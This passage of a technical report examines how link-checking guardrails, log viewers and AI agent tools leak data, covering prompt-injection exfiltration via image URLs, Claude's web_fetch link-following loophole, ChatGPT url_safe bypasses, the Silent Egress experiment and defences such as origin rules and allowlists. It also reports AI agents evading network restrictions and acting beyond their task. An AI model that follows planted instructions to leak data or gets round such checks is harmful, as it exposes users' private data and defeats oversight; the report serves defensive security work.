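Operators of these guardrails could reduce the risk by using the same order of checks, with the allowlist first and the DNS lookup second. But the company already knows that a domain on the allowlist exists, so the lookup only shows that the domain's name servers are working.

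A guardrail could also leave out the subdomain and look up only the registered domain, `parcels.example` instead of `48213.parcels.example`. This borrows the idea behind query name minimization. The model could then signal only by choosing among domains that were already registered, which would limit each lookup as a fixed list of addresses would. The guardrail would no longer detect an invented subdomain, but it would still detect an invented company's domain. WSO2 documents a check of the whole host name, and Portkey lists no setting for leaving part of it out.

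## Logging, scanning and review tools that sent data out

Companies run many other tools that handle suspicious material. Developers read logs to learn why a chatbot misbehaved, antivirus software runs unknown files to see what they do, and security teams scan the links in incoming email. Some of these tools have leaked data by acting on the material they were supposed to record or inspect. These leaks are the closest public evidence on link-checking guardrails. The most similar case is a log viewer that loaded an image from an answer a safety check had already blocked.

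### OpenAI's log viewer

OpenAI logs conversations for developers who build applications on its models, and they can read the logs on its website. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* describes how opening a log could send a customer's private data to an outsider.

To demonstrate this, PromptArmor built a mock version of the software banks use to verify customers' identities. Its AI assistant drew on six sources about a customer, including identity documents, financial information and material from the internet. One source contained planted instructions. When a user asked one of the assistant's suggested questions, the model followed those instructions and wrote an image link to an attacker's server, with the customer's data in the address.

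A second model judged the answer before the user could see it and flagged it. The application did not display the answer, so the user's browser never requested the image and the defence had worked up to this point.

But the flag also marked the conversation for review. A developer would probably start by opening the log, and OpenAI's viewer displayed the logged answer with its formatting, including images. To show the image, the viewer requested the address the model had written. The outsider could then read the customer's passport and financial details in the server's log.

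The third premise holds even though a person was involved, because the developer chose to read a log, not to contact a stranger's server. The fifth premise holds unusually strongly, because blocking the answer made the leak more likely. Developers tend to open conversations that a safety check has flagged.

An application can also use a content security policy, remove image links or show answers as plain text, but these defences protect only its own screen, and the log may still contain the link. PromptArmor shows a reply from the search assistant Perplexity that was left odd and empty after a filter removed an image. A user might well give such a reply a thumbs-down, which in many products sends the conversation to a developer for review.

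The flaw also affected the screens where developers preview an assistant or agent they are building, and a starter application that OpenAI gives them to build on. A developer who kept the starter application's way of displaying answers would have copied the flaw into a new product.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on 17 November 2025 through Bugcrowd, which handles such reports for OpenAI. PromptArmor sent instructions for reproducing the leak three days later and then answered three rounds of questions. On 4 December, Bugcrowd closed the report as "Not applicable". OpenAI said it had not seen the report until PromptArmor published its findings. OpenAI then confirmed the flaw, and on 22 January 2026 it reopened the report and said a fix was under way. As of December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have announced that the fix is finished, though it may have changed the viewer without saying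 so.

OpenAI had known about this kind of leak since 2023. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, in December of that year ChatGPT's web app began checking with an OpenAI service whether an image's address was safe before displaying the image. At first the protection covered only the web app. The same flaw turned up in OpenAI's Codex desktop app for macOS, which loaded images from addresses in a model's answers. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-14898* lists no known exploitation of it. A company has to protect every screen that displays a model's text, including those that only its own staff or developers use.

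### Log4Shell

Logging software can also contact other servers even when nobody reads the log. Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to record what they do. The US Cyber Safety Review Board says developers have built it into millions of systems. In December 2021 the Apache Software Foundation, which publishes Log4j, disclosed a flaw known as Log4Shell, or CVE-2021-44228.

Log4j could replace certain expressions with values it looked up. For some of these lookups it used the Java Naming and Directory Interface (JNDI), which lets a program find things by name, including on other machines. Log4j accepted these expressions from its configuration, which a developer writes, and also from the messages it recorded. Those messages often contain text from strangers, such as the user name in a failed login. The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Log4j CVEs* explains that an attacker who controlled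 part of a log message could make Log4j load code from a server and run it.

As with the blocked answer in OpenAI's log, rejecting the input did not prevent an attack. A website could refuse a strange user name and still be attacked when it logged the refusal.

The consequences went far beyond a leak, because an attacker who can run code on a machine can usually read whatever the program can. Link checkers don't normally let an attacker run code, but the first step of the attack applies to them too. In that step, software that was only supposed to write text down contacted a server because the text named it.

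Apache's first fix, version 2.15.0, turned off lookups in messages by default. Apache later found that fix incomplete in some unusual configurations, where an attacker could still leak information or run code. Version 2.16.0 removed the feature altogether, according to Tenable's *CVE-2021-44228*.

Developers use LangSmith to collect traces, which are records of what an AI application and its model did. OSV's *CVE-2026-25528* (2026) describes a related flaw in which LangSmith's software accepted extra destinations for these traces from the headers of an incoming web request. An outsider could name their own server in a header and receive a copy of the trace. LangSmith's developers fixed the flaw in versions 0.6.3 (Python) and 0.4.6 (JavaScript).

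In this attack, the outsider only had to supply a destination, and LangSmith sent the data there as part of its normal operation. The model did not have to misbehave, whereas in a link-check leak it has to put the secret in the address. Defences against planted instructions would not have helped, because the attack did not depend on them.

### Antivirus sandboxes

Some companies keep employees' computers off the internet, or let them reach only the services their software needs. Antivirus software on these computers can still send files to its maker, sometimes through a central server inside the company. If the software can't classify a file as safe or dangerous, the maker may run the file in a sandbox, an isolated test machine, to see what it does.

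In *The Adventures of AV and the Leaky Sandbox*, Klein and Kotler (2017), of the security company SafeBreach, showed that antivirus makers' sandboxes could give a closed-off computer a way to send data out. They assumed that malware was already running on the computer. The malware put data in a new program and made that program look suspicious, so the antivirus software uploaded it to the maker's sandbox, which ran it. Because the sandbox had internet access, the program could send the data to the researchers' server.

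This is the clearest example of the sixth premise, because the company's security software reconnected the computer after the company had cut it off from the internet.

In February and March 2017, Klein and Kotler tested ten leading antivirus products and got data out through four of them, from Avira, ESET, Kaspersky and Comodo. The other six may also have been vulnerable, since the researchers tried only two simple ways of triggering the software and two of sending the data. ESET's sandboxes blocked web traffic but allowed DNS lookups, which could carry the data out. DNS lookups later allowed the same kind of leak from ChatGPT's code environment.

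The attack was easy to notice because the antivirus software could warn the user and record the event. But the upload would already be on its way by the time anyone investigated. The sandbox usually ran the program minutes or hours later, and sometimes again after days or weeks.

Avira, ESET and Comodo fixed the problem in May 2017. Avira took ten and a half hours. Kaspersky said that concerned customers could turn off uploads or run a private version of its cloud service. VirusTotal, Google's online service for scanning files, had the same weakness and declined to change. It said it keeps its sandboxes online "on purpose", to record how malicious programs communicate with the servers that control them.

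VirusTotal had a good reason to give its sandbox internet access. Some malicious programs do little until they have downloaded a second program, so a sandbox without access may miss what makes them dangerous. Klein and Kotler accept this, and they do not consider the leak a vulnerability in online scanning services, since nobody expects those services to prevent exfiltration. The company that sends files to them is then responsible for preventing it.

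Klein and Kotler suggest a compromise for antivirus makers. A sandbox could allow internet access for a file that came from the internet and has not changed since, because such a file contains no data from the company's computers. It would block access for files created inside the company.

A guardrail could apply a similar rule to links, opening those that arrived from outside and refusing to open those that the model wrote. Its requests would reveal nothing about the company's records if it checked every link in an incoming email before the model read the email. But if it checked only the links that the model repeated in its answer, the model's choice of links could leak information, as it can with a fixed list of addresses.

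### Private links on urlscan.io

Security tools have also exposed private links when nobody was trying to steal them. The website urlscan.io opens links that people submit, records each page's contents and the domains it contacts, and takes a screenshot. Security teams use it to examine suspected phishing pages, and some submit links automatically. If a scan is public, anyone can find the link and the results by searching the site.

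In February 2022, GitHub, which hosts software projects, warned customers that a third party had accidentally leaked the addresses of some of their web pages. The warning prompted the security company Positive Security to look into urlscan.io. PortSwigger's *Urlscan.io API unwittingly leaks sensitive URLs, data* reports that the researchers found password-reset links, requests to sign documents, meeting invitations, PayPal invoices and package-tracking links. Some of these links give access to anyone who finds them.

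Positive Security wrote to many of the people whose email addresses had leaked, but only one organisation replied. It had sent an employee a link to a work contract, and it traced the leak to its own misconfigured security automation software. Many programs that connected to urlscan.io ignored the customer's settings and made the scans public, so those settings may not have been at fault in other cases.

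If a company's security tool publicly scans every link that arrives by email, an outsider could also ask an online service to reset an employee's password, find the reset link on urlscan.io and take over the account. PortSwigger doesn't report anyone doing this, but Positive Security identified clients whose setup allowed it.

Positive Security reported its findings in July 2022, and urlscan.io made its privacy settings easier to see and let teams apply them to all members. *Scan Visibility Best Practices*, which urlscan.io published that month, describes three settings. Anyone can see public scans, only vetted researchers and companies that subscribe can see unlisted scans, and only the customer and any active team can see private scans. The site also added rules for deleting sensitive scans and began reviewing other companies' software that submits links.

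*Scan Visibility Best Practices* (2022) encourages customers to use public or unlisted scans where they can, because a private scan of a malicious page warns nobody else. That is a benefit, but it means a company can't leave the choice of visibility to the scanner. Sophos' *Public URL scanning tools when security leads to insecurity* argues that urlscan.io has no reliable way to filter out private data, because a reset code or order number in an address may not look like one. Johannes Gilger, urlscan.io's chief executive, also acknowledged that such a service will always carry some risk of unintended disclosure.

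Symantec's *Defending Data Requires More than Good Intentions* describes how the company's researchers, like those at Positive Security, used public scans to find private information about people and organisations. In 2026, Antipov reported thousands of key-like links from phishing scanners, which suggests that the problem has continued.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

The table separates what researchers demonstrated from what happened outside their tests.

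| Case | Sender | Signal | Receiver | What triggers the contact or disclosure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's log viewer | The model, following planted instructions | An image request with data in the address | The outsider who planted the instructions | A developer opens the log | Demonstration with a mock application |
| Log4Shell | Whoever gets text into the log | A lookup that the text asks for | Whoever runs the server named in the text | Log4j records the message | Real attacks |
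| LangSmith | The tracing software, misled by an outsider's request | A copy of the trace | The outsider | The application finishes a recorded operation | Published flaw, with no attack described |
| Antivirus sandboxes | Malicious software on the computer | A DNS lookup or web request | Whoever controls the malicious software | The sandbox runs the uploaded file | Demonstration on real products |
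| urlscan.io | A security tool, by mistake | The link in a public scan | Anyone who searches the site | The tool submits the link | Real exposure, with no theft described |

Log4Shell is the only one of these with documented attacks, and nobody knows how many there were. Industrial Cyber's *CSRB report not aware of any significant Log4j-based attacks on critical infrastructure* quotes the Cyber Safety Review Board's finding that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts predicted. But the Board had only anecdotal evidence from security companies. Many organisations did not collect information about attacks, and those that did had little obligation to report them. The Board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

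The other leaks would be even harder to count. The record of a successful theft is on the outsider's server, and the victim may see only a routine request from a trusted tool. The lack of reported attacks is therefore weak evidence that none have happened.

A company can look for stolen data by planting bait. In *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), the security company Dragos describes placing bait in two million prompts to AI services. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that each prompt contained a unique link and fake login keys for an empty cloud account. If someone tried a key, the researchers could tell which prompt it came from. At least three AI providers showed signs of a leak.

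Those leaks came from breaches and poor data handling, not from link checks. But a company could use the same method to test its own chatbot by putting fake keys among the records the model can read. If someone then tried to use one, the company would know that the data had leaked, but not whether a guardrail, a log viewer or something else had sent it.

### A chosen receiver or the public

In the log viewer and antivirus demonstrations, the attacker chose both the data and the server that received it. The site urlscan.io published whatever links its customers' tools submitted, without anyone choosing the data or its destination, so a thief would have had to search the links for something useful.

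A public leak can reach many more people than a leak to a stranger's server, but the company has a better chance of finding and limiting it. *Scan Visibility Best Practices* advises customers to review their own scans regularly, and urlscan.io can delete scans that reveal too much. The company can also cancel an exposed link or change a password. It can't search a stranger's server log or delete a customer's home address from it.

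Some leaks fall between these two. In June, GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-f4xh-w4cj-qxq8* (2026) described another LangSmith flaw, which let an outsider send a request that made a server upload its own files to LangSmith. Only people with access to the company's LangSmith workspace could read them. That group is much smaller than the public, but it could include a junior employee who had no right to see the files.

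Making a scan private keeps the link out of public search results, but urlscan.io still has to open the link, so whoever runs the linked site receives whatever the URL contains. A firewall that lets a guardrail reach only urlscan.io stops the guardrail from contacting that site directly, but urlscan.io can still open the link and publish it. If a guardrail automatically submitted a model's links for public scanning, a customer's address in one of those links could therefore reach both the attacker and the public.

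## Judging a link without contacting it

A guardrail that judges a link by its address alone sends nothing to the site, so the check can't leak data to whoever runs the site. Other guardrails contact links to find broken ones, catch dangerous sites or read pages for planted instructions. Several companies have published ways to do some of this without contacting the site, and some of these methods also catch links that carry data out.

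Three links show how the methods differ. The first, the parcel company's tracking link, is genuine but private. The second leads to a stranger's newly registered domain and has a customer's home address in its path. The third leads to an article on a well-known website that somebody has edited to include instructions for AI models. An ideal monitor would accept the tracking link, refuse the stranger's link and at least warn about the edited article.

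### Scoring the text of an address

LLM Guard, the toolkit that includes URLReachability, also has MaliciousURLs, a scanner that uses a small model to score the address itself. According to Protect AI, scores run from 0 to 1, and the scanner flags links that score above a threshold, which is 0.7 in Protect AI's example. In Protect AI's tests, a check took 0.12 seconds on average on an ordinary cloud server and as little as 0.01 seconds on one with a graphics processor, while URLReachability may wait a full second for a site to reply.

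A classifier of this kind can catch a misspelled bank name, because many phishing addresses contain one. It has much less evidence about the stranger's link, which has the same form as the tracking link, a domain followed by a customer's details. Whether such a link is a leak depends on who owns the domain, which the text of the address doesn't show. The edited article would probably pass too, since its address hasn't changed.

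Protect AI's documentation gives speeds for the scanner but no error rates, so an operator would have to measure the error rates on the application's own links before relying on the threshold.

### Popular domains

Lakera, which sells security software for AI applications, uses a simpler rule. Its detector, described in *Malicious Links*, flags any link whose domain is not among the million most popular. It would flag the stranger's link, because hardly anyone visits a domain registered last week. Disguising the home address in the path would make no difference, because the rule checks only the domain. In this respect it is stronger than a filter that searches URLs for secrets.

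The rule also flags many harmless sites, such as those of a village clinic or a small supplier, and possibly the parcel company's own site. Operators can add their own allowed domains but can't adjust the detector's threshold, so they have to deal with false alarms one domain at a time.

A domain's popularity is also weak evidence that a link is safe, because some of the most popular domains belong to hosting services, where anyone can sign up and publish a page. Lakera tells operators to leave out the subdomain when they add a domain, so an entry for a hosting service would presumably cover all its customers. OpenAI's experience, described below, shows how trusting a domain can fail.

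A monitor can check a link against a list of popular domains without contacting the site, but the check can still send data to another company. Lakera, for example, offers its software as an online service or for customers to run themselves. With the online service, Lakera receives the text it checks, including any private data in the links.

### Asking a reputation service

Google Safe Browsing can check an address by its four-byte hash, without receiving the address itself. In the older arrangement, described on the blog Educated Guesswork, Google sends the browser shortened hashes of the entries on its list of dangerous addresses. The browser compares addresses with this list on the user's device and contacts Google only when it finds a match, to rule out a coincidence, so Google receives nothing about most of the pages people visit.

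Because stored lists go out of date, Google (2024) announced that Chrome would check addresses in real time against a list on Google's servers. Google can add an unsafe site to that list as soon as it discovers the site, and the list can be as long as necessary because it doesn't have to fit on a phone. Chrome sends these queries through a relay run by Fastly, a company that delivers web content for other businesses. 9to5Google explains that this hides the user's IP address from Google and the hashes from Fastly.

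This division protects someone browsing at home better than it protects the customers of a chatbot. A guardrail's requests all come from the company's server, so hiding the IP address hides only which company is asking. The customer's privacy depends on the four-byte hash, which doesn't always protect it. If Google had the four bytes for the full tracking link and knew the form of the company's links, it could compute the hash for all 100,000 possible order numbers and look for a match. The chance that any other order number would also match is about 1 in 43,000. Google has no obvious reason to do this, and the stranger could not do it without Google's records, but a company shouldn't treat a shortened hash as anonymous when the secret has few possible values.

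The larger problem for a guardrail is that Safe Browsing's standard protection catches only sites that Google has already confirmed to be unsafe. A server that only records requests has no fake login page or harmful download for anyone to report. If an attacker used it against a single company, it might never get on Google's list.

New phishing sites are also a problem, and AI models have made it worse. Unit 42 found that attackers register domains that models tend to invent, a practice it calls phantom squatting. It ran 685,339 queries about 913 brands on two models and collected 2.1 million addresses. It predicted some of the domains 18 to 51 days before attackers registered them. In one case, an attacker used an AI coding assistant to build a phishing kit for a domain that Unit 42 had flagged 23 days earlier.

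A reputation service has no reason to list such a domain on the day somebody registers it. A check for dead links does even worse, because it flags the invented link while the link is harmless and accepts it once the attacker's site is running.

Google's *Safe Browsing API* limits the free version to non-commercial use and directs commercial users to a separate product, Web Risk. Reputation services like these differ from scanning services, which open the page themselves. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that AI agents used one of these scanning services to get around restrictions on their internet access.

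### Who supplied the address

An address that existed before the model read a secret can't contain that secret, unless whoever wrote the address already knew it. A monitor can therefore learn a lot from where an address came from, even if it has no information about the site. This report calls a rule based on that idea an origin rule.

Anthropic built such a rule into web_fetch, a tool that lets its model Claude read web pages. Willison (2025) noted the approach in *Claude API* when Anthropic released the tool to developers in September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude can fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, whether from the user's messages, the developer's own tools or earlier searches and fetches. Claude can't fetch an address it has composed itself.

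Ordinary software enforces this rule, so it holds even when planted instructions have misled the model. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who tells the model to add a user's recent answers to an address and visit it. The tool blocks the visit because nobody supplied that exact address.

Anthropic still warned developers of "residual risk". It advised those worried about leaks to switch the tool off, restrict it to known domains or limit the number of fetches, which was unlimited by default.

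### The loophole in Anthropic's rule

In July 2026, a developer illustrated the remaining risk by testing Claude's ordinary chat app, which keeps a summary of the user's past conversations and can search them (Paul, 2026, *The Memory Heist*). Paul first asked Claude to visit Paul's own site with the user's name added to the address. Claude's tool for opening links blocked the request, as Anthropic intended.

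But the tool also accepted links from pages it had already fetched. This let Claude move around a website as a person would, but it also let whoever ran the site decide which addresses Claude could visit next. Paul built a site that generated new links on every page and disguised the planted instructions as a routine check on visiting AI agents. Claude followed one link after another, and its choices of link revealed the user's name, employer and home town to Paul's server, while the conversation looked innocuous.

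Every address in this test satisfied the rule, and none contained anything Claude had written. Claude's choice of links carried the information. A choice among k links carries at most log₂(k) bits, but the site could keep serving new pages, and each choice added to the total.

By 15 July, six days after Paul published, Anthropic had stopped the tool from following links on pages it had fetched, according to Willison. Anthropic did not pay Paul a reward, saying that it had already found the problem. The fix makes Claude less convenient to use. If a report's appendix is on a separate page, for example, Claude now has to find it through a search or ask the user for the address instead of following the link.

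Willison doesn't say whether the fix also covers the version of the tool that developers build into their own products. A later edition of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, which covers Claude Opus 4.8, still listed earlier fetches as a permitted source of addresses. That edition may predate the fix, so developers who handle private data should test whether their version still accepts addresses from earlier fetches.

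Claude still has a smaller choice after the fix, because a search normally returns several results and Claude decides which to open. An outsider could learn from that choice only by running some of the sites in the results, and could no longer create new links during the visit.

### Matching the exact address or the whole domain

Anthropic's rule controls what an agent fetches. Glean, which makes a search tool and AI assistant for companies, applies a similar rule to the links in an assistant's answers, so its rule is closer to a link-checking guardrail. Glean's *Untrusted URL monitoring* describes a monitor that keeps a link if a trusted tool returned it, it is on a trusted domain, or the user supplied it. The monitor labels any other link "fabricated", if it appears nowhere in the conversation or the tools' results, or "untrusted source". An administrator can have the monitor report these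 links or remove the riskier ones from the answer.

The administrator also chooses how closely a link must match what a trusted tool returned. With full matching, the monitor accepts only the exact address, so it rejects a link if the model has added anything to it. Glean calls this the strictest option and says it helps prevent exfiltration. With domain matching, the monitor accepts any address on the same domain, including pages the tool didn't return.

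Full matching would work well for the parcel company. Its order system would return the tracking link, and the monitor would accept only that exact link. Domain matching would be risky for the tool that reads customers' complaints. If a complaint contained a link to the stranger's site, the monitor would accept any link to that site, including one with a home address in it. Administrators can exclude individual tools from the trusted set, and a tool that brings in text from strangers is an obvious candidate.

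Glean makes some exceptions that administrators can't change. If a user mentions a domain, the monitor accepts other addresses on that domain, so that an answer about a company can link to its "about" page. This gives up the protection of exact matching for any site the user mentions. The monitor also always accepts certain addresses that models write inside program code, because removing them would break the code.

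An origin rule can do much of URLReachability's work without sending a request. If a model invents a citation, the address won't match anything its search returned, so the monitor can flag it. It would also flag an invented domain, even one an attacker has registered. But Glean's label "fabricated" is a little too strong, because an unmatched address may be a genuine one the model remembers from its training data. The monitor would also pass a dead link in an old document returned by a trusted tool, because the link has a known source.

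### OpenAI's url_safe check

OpenAI's protection began in December 2023 with url_safe, a service that ChatGPT's web app called before displaying an image. When Embrace The Red examined it that month, OpenAI had not published its criteria for safe addresses. The app refused an address that contained a user's data but still displayed some images from arbitrary domains. On a test site, 9 of 36 similar image addresses passed for no apparent reason, and choosing among them was enough to send a two-letter word.

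Embrace The Red suggested limiting the number of images in each answer and publishing the check's criteria. Keeping the criteria secret may have made the check slightly harder to attack, but it also kept customers from finding out what the check covered.

A more serious weakness was that url_safe trusted some whole domains. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* describes one of them, `windows.net`, a Microsoft domain where cloud customers can rent storage and read the logs of requests to it. In a demonstration, planted instructions got ChatGPT to send the user's recent chat history to a storage account the researcher controlled, where the researcher could read it.

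Embrace The Red reported this weakness and several others in October 2024. Some could still be exploited when it published the demonstration in 2025. Around August of that year, OpenAI added protections that stopped the published attacks.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* (2026) reports an attack that bypassed the guardrails OpenAI had added after the earlier ShadowLeak attack. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from opening links that came from emails unless they appeared in a well-known public index or the user had supplied them.

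### Addresses already known to the public

Later in January 2026, OpenAI explained the general rule behind its protections. An agent can automatically load an address only if an independent crawler has already seen it in public. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If it hasn't seen that exact address, OpenAI either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning.

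The crawler does contact websites, but on its own schedule and for reasons unrelated to any conversation. It might visit the stranger's server, but that visit would reveal nothing about the parcel company's customers.

OpenAI's rule, which requires the complete link to be public already, is safer than trusting whole sites. If whole sites are trusted, a misled model could write a link that starts at a trusted site and redirects to a stranger's, carrying private data with it. Under OpenAI's rule, a link containing a customer's home address normally wouldn't qualify. The model could still use a redirect link that the crawler had found, and the visit might end at a stranger's site, but the link would contain only what was already public. The rule also covers rented storage, because a new link is no longer accepted just because the storage company is reputable.

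OpenAI says only that a public address is "much less likely" to contain a user's private data. Some private links become public, as the password-reset links on urlscan.io did. If a crawler recorded one, the rule would treat it as safe to load, although loading it would reveal little that wasn't already exposed.

A model can also leak information by choosing among public addresses. Embrace The Red described this possibility in 2023 and reports that OpenAI's technical paper on the new rule also acknowledges it. Planted instructions could give each page on a site a meaning, so that the order of the agent's visits would carry a message. Anyone with a large website or blog probably already has enough pages in the index to do this.

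Embrace The Red suggests preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in one session, or storing each page for a few minutes so that a second visit sends no new request. The benefit depends on how many addresses the outsider has. If each of k addresses can receive only one request, the order of the visits can carry at most about

log₂(k!) bits,

where k! is the number of ways to arrange k addresses. For 36 addresses, this comes to about 138 bits per session, which is more than enough for a five-digit order number but too little for a 512-bit encryption key. For 1,000 addresses, the limit is about 8,500 bits. These figures leave out timing, and requests that arrive out of order would reduce them. Embrace The Red had not tested whether OpenAI already does something similar.

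Most companies have no crawler of their own, so to apply OpenAI's rule, their guardrails would have to query somebody else's index. If a guardrail sent the full address, the index's owner would receive any private data in it. The guardrail could send a shortened hash instead, as Safe Browsing does, but this would have the same weakness with short order numbers.

### Three links, five methods

The table shows how each method would probably treat the three links. The entries follow from the published rules, not from a test.

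| Method | Tracking link | Stranger's link | Edited article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address classifier | Probably accepts | May accept | Probably accepts |
| Popularity list | Flags, unless the company is popular or on the operator's list | Flags | Accepts |
| Reputation lookup | Accepts | Accepts until the service lists the domain | Probably accepts |
| Origin rule with exact matching | Accepts if the order system supplied the link | Refuses | Accepts if a trusted search returned it |
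| Public-index rule | Refuses or warns | Refuses or warns | Accepts if the crawler has seen the address |

The classifier and the reputation lookup work best against known or obvious phishing. They do little to stop a deliberate leak, because the stranger can choose an address with no bad history and no suspicious wording. The other methods would stop the stranger's link without recognising the data in it.

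The origin rule fits best for a company whose useful links come from its own systems. The public-index rule suits a research assistant better, because it accepts a link to a real article even if the model produced the link from memory instead of a search. But it can't accept the tracking link, because a customer's order page should never be in a public index.

### Reading a page without another request

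None of the five methods would catch the edited article, because the only thing wrong with it is its text. OpenAI states that its rule does not guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. The crawler may also have recorded the address months before somebody changed the page.

This is NeuralTrust's strongest reason for opening links, but a monitor can often read the page without sending its own request. If an agent is going to use a page, the agent's tool has to fetch it anyway. Lakera recommends scanning what the tool returns before passing it to the model. The site then receives one request instead of two, and the monitor scans the same text that the model will read.

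A site can give different visitors different pages. According to Willison, Paul's site showed the planted instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude. A guardrail that fetched the page separately, without identifying itself as Claude, might have received a harmless version and approved it.

A page can also be read from a stored copy without contacting the site. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people at higher risk of attack. In this mode, ChatGPT's web search uses only cached content, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more*. If a monitor and a model both use the same stored copy, later edits to the live page don't affect the model, but they can still affect a user who clicks the link.

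Lockdown Mode also shows how much strict protection can limit a product. Search results may be out of date or missing, ChatGPT doesn't display images from the web in ordinary answers, and its agent and deep research features don't work. Willison (2026) approves of the design because it doesn't rely on an AI system that an attacker could mislead, but infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker. *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Check Point Research still got data out through a feature that Lockdown Mode's restrictions did not cover.

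### False alarms

A strict rule is useful only if people respond sensibly when it flags a link. OpenAI shows the user the address and warns that the link isn't verified and may include information from the conversation. The user can then copy the link or open it anyway. This works if warnings are rare and the private data is easy to recognise. If the parcel company used the public-index rule, every customer who asked about an order would get a warning about a genuine link. They would soon learn to ignore these warnings, probably including one about the stranger's link.

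Loosening the rule to cover whole domains would reduce the warnings but bring back the problem with redirects and rented storage. The company would do better to have its guardrail accept a link only if the order system had returned that exact address or a public index contained it, and remove any other link from the answer without asking the customer. Some customers would then lose a useful link, such as one to a page published that morning.

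The guardrail would also still accept broken links. To catch those, the company can test the fixed pages on its own website on a regular schedule that doesn't depend on what the chatbot writes. The remaining links would occasionally lead a customer to an error page, but that is a minor problem compared with exposing other customers' addresses.

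## Limiting where a checking tool can connect

Some pages have to be opened before anyone can judge them. Suppose the parcel company's staff use an assistant that summarises complaints, and customers often link to the small shops that sold them the missing goods. The company wants a monitor to check those pages for planted instructions, but it has no stored copies, so either the monitor or the assistant's own tool has to fetch them. The company can still choose where the program that fetches them runs and which servers that program may reach.

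### What a separate machine protects

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, recommends in *A10 2021 Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* (2021) putting the part of an application that fetches outside material on a separate network. If an outsider then gets the program to request an internal address, the request can't reach any internal system. If a page attacks the browser that opens it, the attacker gains a machine that holds little of value. Removing the machine's credentials would also keep an intruder from getting the kind of access that made the Capital One theft possible.

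These measures protect the company's network from the page, but the link can still carry data out because the separate machine sends the site the full address. *Silent Egress* similarly argues that sandboxes for AI agents limit access to files but help little when the agent is supposed to make web requests.

Running the checking tool on a separate machine can even create a leak if an operator puts that machine outside the company's firewall so that it can open any page. The tool may then reach addresses that the model cannot.

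A monitor can also be isolated by giving it no outside connection. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports on advice the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in August 2026. For particularly high-risk work, the NCSC considers a disconnected environment, with tools and information downloaded beforehand, the most robust approach. A disconnected monitor can't leak data by contacting a link, but it also can't open new pages. The NCSC's four levels of network restriction range from unrestricted access to no external access with a locally hosted model, and a monitor that has to fetch pages needs something in between.

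### Official advice on outbound connections

The NCSC advises organisations to deny network access by default where possible and use an allowlist to permit only the connections an agent needs. If the agent needs the internet and an allowlist can't provide enough control, a proxy (a server that makes requests on behalf of other programs) can hold any communication outside the agreed limits until a person approves it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* notes that formal guidance will eventually replace this advice.

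The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) similarly recommends isolation, rate limits and human approval for actions where mistakes could do serious harm, including network egress. Its co-authors include the NCSC and the US agencies CISA and NSA.

Both documents are about AI agents, but a guardrail that contacts addresses written by a model needs the same controls. The guardrail may also be easier to overlook. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that an agent's tools may operate outside the part of the system the operator monitors, and that a malfunctioning tool could leak data unnoticed.

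Organisations that know the risks well have also had to tighten their rules. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the AI Security Institute, the UK body that tests advanced models, reports that it gave agents internet access during hacking tests. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access to act beyond their task, including against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests and restricted internet access before resuming most of its work.

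The table lists the main controls and the premise of a leak that each one removes.

| Control | Premise it removes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate machine without credentials | None | The machine may reach more sites than the model can |
| Allowlist of exact addresses | 1: the sender can shape the address | The choice among listed addresses still carries information |
| Allowlist of domains | 4: an outsider can observe the contact | An outsider can read requests to a listed domain |
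| One proxy for the model and the monitor | 6: the monitor can reach places that the model cannot | Loose rules let both of them leak data |
| Filtered DNS | 4, for lookups | The monitor can use another resolver |
| Redirect checks | 4, for requests after the first | The checker follows a redirect before checking it |
| Stored copies | 4 | The store fetches any page it lacks |
| Rate limit | None, but it limits the amount | One freely written address may be enough |
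| A person's approval | 3: the monitor contacts the address without a person deciding | People approve harmful requests |

If a control blocks a link before anything leaves the company's network, the fifth premise is also false for that link, because the block comes before any contact.

### The Silent Egress experiment

*Silent Egress*, by four researchers at eBay, compares several of these controls in one experiment. The researchers built an assistant on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, and ran everything on their own machines. In each run, the user asked the assistant to summarise a web page. The assistant automatically loaded a preview of the page, which contained planted instructions to send a made-up secret to an attacker's server. The model could send the secret using a tool for making web requests.

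The researchers tested 16 combinations, running each 30 times. They put the instructions in one of four parts of the page, delivered the page directly or through redirects, and had the model send the secret all at once or in four pieces.

In 423 of the 480 runs (88%), the model sent data to the attacker's server. In 120 control runs with harmless pages, it never contacted that server. The final answer looked harmless in 95% of the successful attacks, so a monitor reading only the answers would have missed nearly all of them. Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable. The model contacted the server in 238 of the 240 runs where the attacker asked for the whole secret at once, and in 185 of the 240 where the attacker asked for it in pieces.

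The researchers then tested defences against one of the attacks that had always worked, with 30 runs for each defence.

| Defence | Share of runs in which data left |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Labels marking web content as untrusted | 100% |
| Stricter system prompt | 66.7% |
| Labels and stricter system prompt | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 0% |
| "Redirect detection" | 0% |
| Filter for words associated with secrets | 0% |
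| Filter for random-looking text | 0% |
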